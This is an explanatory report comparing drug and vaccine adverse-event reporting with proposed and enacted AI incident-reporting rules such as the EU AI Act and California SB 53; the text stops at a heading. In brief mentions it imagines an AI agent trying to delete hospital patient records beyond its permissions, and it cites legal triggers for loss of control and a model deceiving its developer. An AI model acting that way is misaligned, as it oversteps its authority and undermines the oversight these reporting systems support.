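# Drug and vaccine safety reporting as a model for reporting everyday and catastrophic AI harms

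## How suspected side effects of drugs and vaccines are reported

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines and vaccines for harm, mostly after they have gone on sale. It relies on spontaneous reports, in which a patient, clinician or manufacturer notices a health problem after a dose and describes it to a regulator, without anyone having set up a study. Regulators invite these reports from almost everyone, so they range from sore arms to fatal blood clots, and someone has to find the serious cases among the minor ones. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have people report harms from artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way.

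People report adverse events, meaning any harmful occurrences after use of a drug or vaccine, whether or not the product caused them. *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* (2025), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report for the US Congress, defines an adverse event as any health problem that happens after a vaccination. The definition is deliberately broad, so a heart attack the day after a flu shot is an adverse event, and so is a headache. Whether the vaccine contributed to either is considered later.

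### Why trials miss rare harms

Companies test drugs and vaccines before regulators license them, in trials that can involve thousands of patients. Trials of that size can find common harms but are often too small to detect rare ones.

If none of the n people who take a drug suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on the risk of that harm is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". If each person's risk is p, the chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, the conventional cutoff. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if none of 3,000 trial participants had a clot, the true risk could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that risk, about 1,000 of every million people who took the drug would have a clot.

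Trials are even more likely to miss rarer harms. At a true risk of 1 in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people on the drug has a 74% chance of recording no cases, and at 1 in 100,000 the chance is 97%. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 people on the drug. A single case in a trial would seldom show whether the drug caused it, since people who take no drug also have clots.

Clinical trials can miss side effects partly because they are small. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers run trials in tightly controlled settings and often exclude vulnerable patients. Trials are also short, so they can miss delayed effects.

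Thalidomide was a failure of this second kind. Women took the drug, a sedative, for morning sickness, and it caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. The makers had not tested for this harm in early pregnancy, though it was not especially rare among babies exposed then. The disaster came to light in the early 1960s and showed how little countries knew about each other's cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded in 1968 with its Programme for International Drug Monitoring, through which countries began to share individual case reports, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS).

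### The four main databases

- **VigiBase** is the WHO's global database and the largest of its kind. Barrett and colleagues, who work at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, put it at 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026, up from about 36 million three years earlier.
- **FAERS**, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, covers drugs and biologic medicines (those made from living material) for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It held 32,815,201 reports on 11 March 2026, as Lakhan (2026) found in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*. Just under a third came from outside the United States.
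- **VAERS**, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, dates from 1990. The FDA runs it with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The FDA's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Questions and Answers* gives its size as over 2 million reports.
- **EudraVigilance** serves the European Economic Area. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 31.2 million reports relating to nearly 17.9 million separate cases, because one case may bring an initial report and several follow-ups. Nearly 1.8 million reports on medicines already in use arrived in 2025.

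Adding these totals together would count some cases more than once, because the same case often appears in several databases. VigiBase in particular pools reports from national systems.

Since 11 March 2026, the FDA has displayed adverse event reports for drugs and vaccines on one platform, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA and the CDC still jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and its website and reporting requirements have not changed, according to Fiscus's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*.

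The proportion of minor reports varies a great deal between systems. Most VAERS reports concern things like fever and arm soreness. In FAERS, by Lakhan's count, 54.6% of reports were categorized as "serious" and a further 8.8% involved a death, so little more than a third were non-serious. An AI reporting system based on this model might therefore not receive mostly minor reports the way VAERS does.

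### The life of one report

If a 45-year-old woman in the United States develops a blood clot in her calf nine days after a vaccination, she, her husband, her doctor or the manufacturer can report it to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone. Whoever reports it need not believe that the vaccine caused the clot.

Vaccine manufacturers must report to VAERS every adverse event that comes to their attention, according to the VAERS website. Health care providers are required to report only events on an official table that occur within a stated time after the shot and events that the manufacturer lists as a reason not to give further doses. Knowingly filing a false VAERS report is a federal crime. For drugs, reporting to FAERS is largely voluntary for clinicians and consumers, while manufacturers have a legal duty to report. Reports from European patients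 and doctors reach EudraVigilance through national regulators and the companies that hold the licences, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EudraVigilance* user manual.

The United States may soon reimburse doctors who report suspected side effects. The US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a vaccine sceptic, announced a plan to do so on 8 October 2026, according to Alvarado's *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (2026). The plan would also require electronic health records to capture vaccine-related adverse events and would update VAERS, according to History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed by the Diseases They Prevent* (2026).

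To report a suspected vaccine side effect, a patient's doctor fills in a form online or sends it by fax or post. According to the CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the form identifies the vaccine and gives the dates of the shot and the first symptom. It also covers demographic details such as age and sex, any illness the patient has at the time, current medicines, medical history and any bad reactions to earlier vaccinations.

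Reports are often incomplete. In FAERS, 38.5% don't give the patient's age and 12.4% don't give their sex. Much of the useful detail may be in a free-text account of what happened, which is harder to search by computer.

**Coding.** The doctor might write "clot in left calf" and the husband "blocked vein in her leg". So that these can be counted together, coders translate each description into a term from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), an international vocabulary for medical events. Here the term would probably be "deep vein thrombosis". Coders use a second dictionary to standardise product names. The databases also follow an international standard for the layout of a report, ICH E2B, which lets organisations pass cases to one another.

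A code records what somebody reported, and it can look more definite than the facts behind it. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) describes a study that compared VAERS reports of hepatitis in children and adults. The study included any report coded with the word "hepatitis", whether or not a doctor had confirmed the diagnosis.

If a patient's doctor, her husband and the vaccine's manufacturer all report the same blood clot, VAERS has three reports of one case, and the duplicates need to be removed. Duplicates also arise when staff fail to link a follow-up to the original report, or when someone sends the same case to more than one organisation. Cases from medical journals are especially likely to be duplicated because many organisations and companies read the same journals. The European Medicines Agency reduces this duplication by screening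 the literature on the companies' behalf.

Left in place, duplicates inflate the count for a product and can make a pattern out of one patient. Finding them is harder than it sounds, since reports seldom carry a name. Barrett and colleagues describe the program that searches VigiBase:

1. It compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and name events that affect the same body system.
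2. It adds points for each matching detail, and more points for an uncommon match. Two reports of the same rare drug score higher than two reports of paracetamol.
3. It deducts points for mismatches. The penalty is smaller for adverse events than for drugs, because two people often describe or code the same event differently.
4. It looks for shared dates, including dates in the free text, and a statistical classifier then labels the pair as duplicate or not.

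In tests, 92% of the pairs of vaccine reports that the program flagged were real duplicates, compared with 54% of the pairs of drug reports. The program found 80–85% of known vaccine duplicates and 40–86% of known drug duplicates, depending on the country or agency that supplied the test cases. The tests excluded COVID-19 vaccine reports, whose volume and patterns are unusual, so the vaccine figures may not apply to mass vaccination campaigns. Duplicates are harder to identify in these campaigns because they generate similar reports about different people, such as thirty children of the same age who all develop a fever after being vaccinated on the same morning. The cleaned databases therefore still contain some duplicates and may have lost a few genuine cases.

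Until May 2025, the public VAERS data files held only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. They now also include later reports from other senders, which has made the files larger without adding any adverse events.

The FDA says VAERS staff review reports within days. If the outcome makes a report serious, as a hospital stay for the clot would, staff ask for health records, though they do not obtain follow-up records on every report, according to CDC's *About VAERS and the Collected Data*. FDA reviewers check whether the vaccine's official labelling already covers the event and watch for unusual trends in particular manufacturing lots.

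They cannot determine from any of this whether the vaccine caused this woman's clot. They would need to know, among other things, how many people had the vaccine and how often clots occur without it, and the reports contain neither number.

### From reports to signals

Reviewers can notice that her case resembles others. A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and an event, strong enough to justify investigation but not proof of cause. The CDC uses the word for patterns or unusually high numbers of reports, while the European Medicines Agency's definition allows a signal to be based on a single observed reaction. In the process CIOMS describes, experts first decide which signals to prioritize, then check that the evidence in the reports is sound, and then evaluate the suspected link with independent data, such as a study designed to test it.

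In Europe in 2025, the agency received nearly 1.8 million reports, its staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed ones. The three figures don't describe successive stages of one process, because reviewers also search older reports and the scientific literature, the 1,201 concern only substances in medicines with an EU-wide licence, and national regulators contributed 27 of the 60. The agency's own staff contributed the other 33, which suggests that roughly 3% of the potential signals they review in detail go on to the committee. About 85% of the 60 drew on EudraVigilance data, so spontaneous reports contribute to most of the signals the committee assesses.

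### The range of harms from AI

The vocabulary for AI is newer and less settled. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm, so reporting one requires a judgment about cause that reporting an adverse event does not. The husband who reports a clot needs to know only that it came after the vaccination, but someone who lost money after taking a chatbot's advice must, on a strict reading, decide that the advice led to the loss before reporting it. A reporting system for AI could relax this requirement by accepting suspected incidents, as drug regulators in effect do with side effects.

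A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might try to delete a hospital's patient records and fail only because it lacks permission.

Catastrophic harm has no single agreed threshold, but the term usually refers to mass deaths or to damage that a society would struggle to recover from. AI has not yet caused such an event. A fatal blood clot is among the worst harms that a single drug or vaccine report describes, and a regulator who misses the first case can still learn from the tenth. AI harms range from a wrong answer about a train time to an event that might kill thousands of people at once, with no earlier case in any database. It is unclear whether one reporting system can handle both.

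## The proposal to copy drug safety reporting for AI

The idea began in health care. In 2021 Peter Embí, a physician and professor of biomedical informatics, proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for a counterpart to pharmacovigilance. It refers to the scientific work of evaluating and monitoring the algorithms that hospitals use, and of understanding and preventing their adverse effects. According to the Regenstrief Institute, the medical research organisation where he then worked, Embí was concerned that a tool that helps patients in one place can harm them in another, because the data, the setting and the way staff use it all change. In slides for a US government advisory committee, Embí (2024) compared this work directly with monitoring drugs.

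*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) goes through drug safety practice step by step and proposes an equivalent for medical AI. Anyone in contact with a system, including patients, could report an "adverse AI-system reaction". Like a drug report, it would describe the patient and the harm, but it would also include the software version, the programs that processed the data and the events that led to the error. Hospitals would agree on common terms, as drug regulators did with MedDRA.

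Doctors sometimes check whether a drug caused a reaction by stopping it to see whether the reaction goes away, and occasionally by giving it again to see whether the reaction comes back. For AI, Balendran and colleagues suggest reproducing the error under the same conditions, then removing parts of the system one at a time to find the part responsible. An engineer can repeat a failure many times without endangering anyone, so some AI failures may be easier to investigate than drug reactions, if someone kept the inputs and the version of the system that failed.

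Dixon and Frase (2024) took the idea beyond health care in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They found only two organisations that were actively collecting AI incidents of all kinds, and both relied on the public to send in news stories. One collection, the AI Incident Database, had linked 2,813 reports to 547 incidents by September 2023. The other, the AIAAIC Repository, left out anything about artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

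Dixon and Frase wanted three channels for reporting AI incidents. Organisations would have a legal duty to report certain incidents, professionals and other groups could report voluntarily, and members of the public and journalists could send in what they saw. One government body would set minimum requirements for all three, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents, as transport safety boards investigate crashes. They were wary of relying on voluntary reporting alone, which in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

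### The 2025 proposals

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for adverse event reporting for AI. It starts from the premise that companies know far more than regulators about how their AI systems behave, and that tests before release cannot anticipate every use. AI tests also have a problem that drug trials don't, because other companies can modify a model after its release and use it in settings its developer never considered.

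The authors reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety, and drew five design features from them. They then looked for those features in 11 existing systems. Four of the 11 monitor medical products, including FAERS and VAERS. The others cover aviation, road vehicles, cybersecurity, data breaches and AI incidents, so the proposal borrows from several industries besides medicine. Since the authors selected the studies, the review supports the five features as sensible practice more than as proven causes of success:

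1. **Reportable events.** The rules should start with a narrow, clear definition of what people must report.
2. **Continuous evaluation.** Officials should review the definition regularly and revise it. California, for example, has amended its data breach law to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.
3. **Penalties and liability protections.** A company that reports promptly and openly should escape punishment unless it was wilfully negligent or committed misconduct.
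4. **Mandatory and voluntary reporting.** Core AI developers should have a duty to report, while users and the businesses that build on their models may choose to.
5. **Data access.** Agencies should share reports with one another, and the public should have access to anonymised data.

Under this plan, mandatory reports would at first cover only severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches. Voluntary reports would cover lesser harms. The plan starts narrowly because vague or broad duties bring in too many poor reports, which hide real threats and discourage companies from taking part. VAERS takes the opposite approach, and people who design reporting systems disagree about which approach suits AI better.

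Gailmard and colleagues would also use existing channels wherever possible. An AI failure in a medical device would go to the FDA, and one in aviation to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other staff report safety problems in confidence. They acknowledge that reports can't show how large a risk is without data on how often people use the system, and that people can report only what they recognise as a reportable event. They also acknowledge that a narrow focus on severe events might direct scarce resources towards speculative harms and away from existing ones such as bias.

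*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter Stanford HAI policy brief by the same group, uses social media as a cautionary example. Nobody required the platforms to monitor or report harms systematically, and policymakers learned of the damage to mental health only after it had become a crisis.

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three academics to lead a study of AI policy. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), has a chapter on adverse event reporting. Gailmard and Spence were among its writers, and their co-author Daniel Ho was a senior adviser. Some of its authors had written a similar recommendation in 2023 for the National AI Advisory Committee, a US federal advisory body. Because these proposals come from an overlapping group of people, their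 agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

The California chapter lists four benefits:

- Regulators would learn about harms that they had not thought to look for.
- Companies would have a reason to fix problems before they became expensive accidents.
- Government and industry would exchange information faster and in a common format.
- The cost would be low, because a company pays for reporting only when something goes wrong and agencies can reuse existing systems.

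It also names three challenges. The definition of a reportable event has to be broad enough to cover unforeseen harms but narrow enough to be useful. Agencies need staff to read and investigate the reports. People often don't report even when the law requires it, as studies of vaccine reactions have found.

The proposal promises low costs, but a reporting system needs staff. Bommasani and colleagues note that the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reports may cost billions of dollars over ten years. They argue that the benefits probably far exceed this cost, and that reporting is cheap compared with other ways of regulating AI. Both points may be right, but an agency would still need funding to hire staff before it could read the reports.

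Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary of the results. This would be a large departure from drug regulation, which requires a company to report a drug's side effects however good its trials were. If tests of AI models miss harms, which is the main reason for wanting a reporting system, the exemption would remove reports from the companies with the most information to share.

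### Drugs are one model among several

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare a wider set of precedents from nine US industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care). They describe reporting systems along seven dimensions, which the table applies to US drug and vaccine reporting and to the Stanford authors' plan.

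| Dimension | Options | US drug and vaccine reporting | Stanford plan for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Mainly learning | Mainly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, third parties, governments | Anyone, to federal health agencies | Developers and users, to a central intake that alerts the relevant agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety | Safety and security first |
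| Level of risk | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss, harm | Mostly suspected harm | Severe events first |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for manufacturers, mostly voluntary for others | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential | Confidential or anonymous channels |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Public data, review and regulatory action | Sharing between agencies, and public data |

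Designers have the most trouble with the first row. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, which they are less likely to do if the agency that reads the report can fine them. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, and suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems.

This is one reason many writers prefer aviation as a model for voluntary AI reports. The US aviation regulator handed the running of its Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or pilots. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. When the US rail regulator tried the same arrangement, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers might behave more like the railways, since the developers compete fiercely and already withhold details of their models and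 training data.

This debate continues, but China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by November 2025, according to the conference version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2026). California's law dates from September 2025, three months after the policy report. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and it creates a hotline for the public. Dai and colleagues have studied a system that would gather reports from people affected by AI systems.

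### AI medical devices already have a reporting system

One adverse event system already covers some AI products. By August 2024, the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, including software that reads scans and apps that measure blood sugar. Their manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as any malfunction that would likely cause one if it happened again. The reports go into the MAUDE database, which also holds reports on devices without AI, such as hip implants.

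Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, far fewer than the millions of reports on drugs. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works through a phone app account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). Babic and colleagues warn that these two products are not necessarily the worst, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting and nobody knows how often people use each device.

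Babic and colleagues report that fewer than five AI devices account for more than 98% of reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by product code, the FDA's category for a type of device, in which the four largest codes hold 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. A few products clearly account for most of the reports, but AI devices may not differ much from other devices in this respect.

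The reports lack basic details. None gives the location of the event, and 73% don't show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. About 91% describe malfunctions and 9% injuries. Only two describe deaths, and in both cases the user's spouse told the company about the death, with no sign that the glucose monitor was involved. Two reports of a patient-monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts are listed only as malfunctions, although the same fault could kill someone.

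Some AI failures would not appear in any single report. Suppose a program estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This isn't necessarily an error, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program makes the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no individual doctor or patient would notice. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to training data and on the conditions in which hospitals use the device.

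Two later studies compare reports with recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for other devices the FDA cleared by the same route. This could mean AI devices are safer, or that people notice their failures less often.

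Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 AI devices and found MAUDE reports for 52 of them. Manufacturers recalled 14 of those 52 (27%), compared with 29 of the 851 devices without reports (3%). But most of the recalls, 29 out of 43, involved devices with no MAUDE report, and 22 of these had no safety notice from regulators in 18 European countries either. The researchers searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports. The comparison also doesn't establish that the reports came before the recalls.

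Of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, only 16% described harm and 4% near misses, according to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of safety in medical AI. The review found no estimate of how often AI harms patients per use. It also cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates, so a report about one version may not apply to the version now in use.

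AI harms should be relatively easy to report when they involve medical devices. Each device has a known manufacturer with a legal duty to report, and trained staff are often present when it fails. Neither is usually true when someone takes bad advice from a chatbot at home.

### The argument in six premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument step by step. For reporting on the drug model to protect people from both routine and catastrophic AI harms, six things have to be true:

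1. People notice harms from AI systems and report them.
2. Whoever receives the reports can sort them by severity, so that staff reach the gravest ones quickly.
3. When a system is causing a particular harm, the pattern stands out statistically from the other reports.
4. Investigators can confirm or reject a signal using other evidence, such as usage records or a repeat of the failure.
5. Catastrophes give warnings, in the form of earlier or milder events that people can report.
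6. Someone with the power to change or withdraw the system acts on the finding in time.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Thousands of users might report that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but a regulator might be unable to confirm it because the company won't release its usage records. An agency might confirm a fault but have no power to make anyone fix it. Sorting reports well doesn't help if victims never realise that an AI system was involved, as when an automated tool rejects their loan applications.

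The fifth premise matters mainly for catastrophes. Drug regulators can usually manage without it, because they can learn from the first cases of a fatal side effect. But if the first serious event is the catastrophe, only reports made before it are useful.

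## Serious and unexpected: how reports are put on a fast or a slow track

Drug regulators receive far more reports than their staff can study closely, so they need a quick way to decide which ones come first. They look at whether the event was serious and whether it was unexpected, meaning that the product's official labelling doesn't already cover it. Both terms have technical definitions, and in the United States they determine whether a drug company has 15 days to send in a report or, in some cases, more than a year.

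### Serious is not the same as severe

The definition of "serious" comes from a guideline that regulators and drug companies agreed in 1994 through ICH, the international body that harmonises drug rules. According to FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), which sets out the guideline, an event is serious if it does one of the following:

- results in death
- threatens the patient's life
- puts the patient in hospital or prolongs a hospital stay
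- causes lasting or significant disability
- is a birth defect

Doctors and companies can also class an "important medical event" as serious if it endangers the patient or needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. The guideline's examples include drug dependence and convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay.

Severity, unlike seriousness, describes how intense a symptom is. A severe headache can still be non-serious if the person recovers at home. A mild stroke is serious because it usually means a hospital stay and may leave a disability. Outcomes are also easier to agree on than intensity. Two doctors may disagree about how bad a headache was, but rarely about whether the patient spent the night in hospital.

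An event counts as "life-threatening" only if the patient was at risk of death when it happened. It doesn't count if it could have killed the patient only in a more severe form, so a rash isn't life-threatening just because a worse allergic reaction can be. This definition works for drugs, since the worse reactions will produce reports of their own, but it suits catastrophic AI harms much less well.

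Seriousness alone doesn't shorten the queue much, since most reports in FAERS are serious or fatal.

### What "expected" means

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, which reproduces the US regulation in full, defines an event as unexpected if the drug's current labelling doesn't include it. An expected event is therefore one that someone has already observed and put in the labelling, rather than one that an expert could have predicted. If a drug slows the heart, a pharmacologist might well predict that some patients will faint, but fainting is still unexpected until the labelling mentions it.

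An event also counts as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the one in the labelling. If the labelling lists only hepatitis, then hepatic necrosis, in which liver tissue dies, is unexpected. If it lists only strokes in general, a stroke from inflamed blood vessels in the brain is unexpected.

ICH's *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2025), a revised guideline for drugs already on sale, closes some loopholes:

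- A company that is unsure whether an event is expected should treat it as unexpected.
- If a patient dies of a known side effect, the event is unexpected unless the labelling specifically warns that this side effect can be fatal.
- A side effect that the labelling attributes to a whole class of drugs isn't automatically expected for each drug in the class.

These rules all push doubtful cases towards faster reporting. They matter because the company classifies its own cases, and it would often find a later deadline more convenient.

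### The deadlines for drugs

The two properties give four kinds of event. The table shows how long companies have to report each kind once a drug is on sale.

| | Unexpected | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious** | US: 15 days. EU: 15 days | US: periodic report. EU: 15 days |
| **Non-serious** | US: periodic report. EU: 90 days | US: periodic report. EU: 90 days |

In the United States, the 15 days run from the day the company first receives the information, even if that information is incomplete. The company must then investigate promptly and send any new information within 15 days of receiving it. Under ICH guidelines, a valid report needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an event.

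Everything else goes into periodic reports, which US companies send every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. An annual report is due within 60 days of the anniversary of the approval, so a case that reaches the company just after one anniversary might not reach the FDA for about 14 months.

In the EU, reporting deadlines don't depend on whether a reaction is expected. Companies have 15 days to report any serious suspected reaction, even one already listed in the labelling.

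Trials have an even faster track. If a trial participant has a fatal or life-threatening reaction that is unexpected and that the drug may have caused, the 1994 guideline gives the sponsor seven days to notify regulators and eight more to send a fuller report. The deadlines are short because regulators may want to stop the trial.

The US scheme is weak at catching increases in known side effects. Suppose a drug's labelling lists liver failure, and a manufacturing change makes it ten times as frequent. Each case is serious but expected, so each goes on the slow track. The 1994 guideline recommends telling regulators quickly about a clinically important rise in a serious, expected reaction. But in 1997 the FDA dropped its requirement for expedited reports of increased frequency for drugs already on sale, so its reviewers have to find such increases in the accumulated data.

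### Events that need only one report

Some events are so alarming that a single report justifies a closer look. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of these "designated medical events". EMA's *Signal management* describes them as inherently serious and often related to medicines, and calls the list a "safety net". Reviewers give these reports special attention whatever the statistics show. The list has 62 items, including anaphylactic shock, blindness and liver failure, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

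The list exists because statistical screening compares numbers of reports, so it can detect almost nothing from a single report. Doctors can still learn a lot from one case of an event that seldom happens without a drug, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. The EMA leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, since reviewers can learn very little about a drug from one heart attack in a 70-year-old who was taking it.

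It isn't clear that the list speeds up the detection of safety problems. Among 4,520 signals that regulators and researchers made public between 1986 and 2020, those about designated events were based on a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for other events. That is a small difference for a list meant to make single reports count, although some of the 15 may have arrived after reviewers had noticed the problem. Both kinds of signal took about a decade from the first report to publication. Report quality seemed to matter much more. When the reports on a designated event were well documented, with details such as the dose, timing and outcome, the median delay was two years.

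### The Johnson & Johnson pause

Very few cases can be enough to pause the use of a vaccine. On 13 April 2021, six weeks after Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine was authorised, two senior US health officials recommended that doctors pause its use. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) cited six cases of a rare type of blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses, or fewer than one per million.

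All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after the shot. They had clots in the veins that drain blood from the brain and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. This combination is odd because people with too few platelets usually bleed too much rather than clot. European doctors had recently described the same combination in people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses similar technology. Ordinary leg clots after the shot would have been much harder to tell apart from the clots people get anyway.

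The pause also gave doctors time to learn that heparin, the usual treatment for a clot, could be dangerous for these patients. The agencies could warn them straight away, even though nobody yet knew how common the problem was.

Ten days later, a committee of outside experts that advises the CDC had better numbers. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed cases among about 7.98 million doses. All 15 patients were hospitalized, and three had died. The rate was 7.0 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49, and 0.9 per million for older women. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 1.6 million vaccinated people to rule out a risk as small as 15 in 7.98 million.

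The committee compared this risk with the vaccine's benefits. In the models, resuming vaccination for all adults led to 26 cases of the clotting syndrome over six months and prevented between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume, with a new warning. The four members who voted no wanted stronger wording about the risk to women under 50. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

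The pause reduced the share of people willing to take this vaccine from 49% to 19% within a few days. Acting on six reports is easier to defend when the harm is distinctive and people have alternatives, such as the two other vaccines available to Americans.

The case also shows a limit of the definition of "serious". Schuchat and Marks told recently vaccinated people to contact a doctor if they developed a severe headache. Such a headache by itself is a standard example of a non-serious event, but after this vaccine it could be an early symptom of a clot in the brain. If reports were sorted only by outcome, the headache would stay on the slow track until the patient reached hospital.

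### The deadlines for AI

Four sets of rules now give AI developers deadlines for reporting incidents. They differ in whom they cover and what they count.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Little practical effect until 2 December 2027 |
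| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories that develop the most capable models | As above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for others | Underlying legal duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Tampering with or theft of a model that leads to death or injury; loss of control that does so; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
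| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, lending and policing, and those that serve as safety parts in regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that define these systems. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 73 applies to almost nothing. Most systems already on the market by those dates will remain outside the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, so Article 73 may never require reports about them.

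Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same amendment gives the EU's AI Office sole authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Serious incident reports about these systems will go to the Office instead of national regulators.

The code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code specifies how many days they have. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has begun to use its powers, and by late November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

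Several of these deadlines are tighter than the ones for drugs, but the AI rules leave the company more room to decide whether it owes a report. When a patient or doctor reports a side effect on their own initiative, ICH treats the event as a suspected reaction even if the reporter doesn't mention a cause, so the drug company can't withhold the report on the grounds that it doubts the drug was responsible. Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that investigates slowly or interprets "reasonable likelihood" strictly will report less.

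None of the four sets of rules has a slow track for individual incidents. A drug company eventually reports its minor cases as well as its serious ones, but these rules don't require AI developers to report minor incidents. A separate California law on companion chatbots, signed in 2025, is a partial exception. Starting in July 2027, it requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

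The AI rules also do not distinguish expected from unexpected incidents. A developer must report a qualifying incident even if it has already documented that kind of failure.

### Three hard cases

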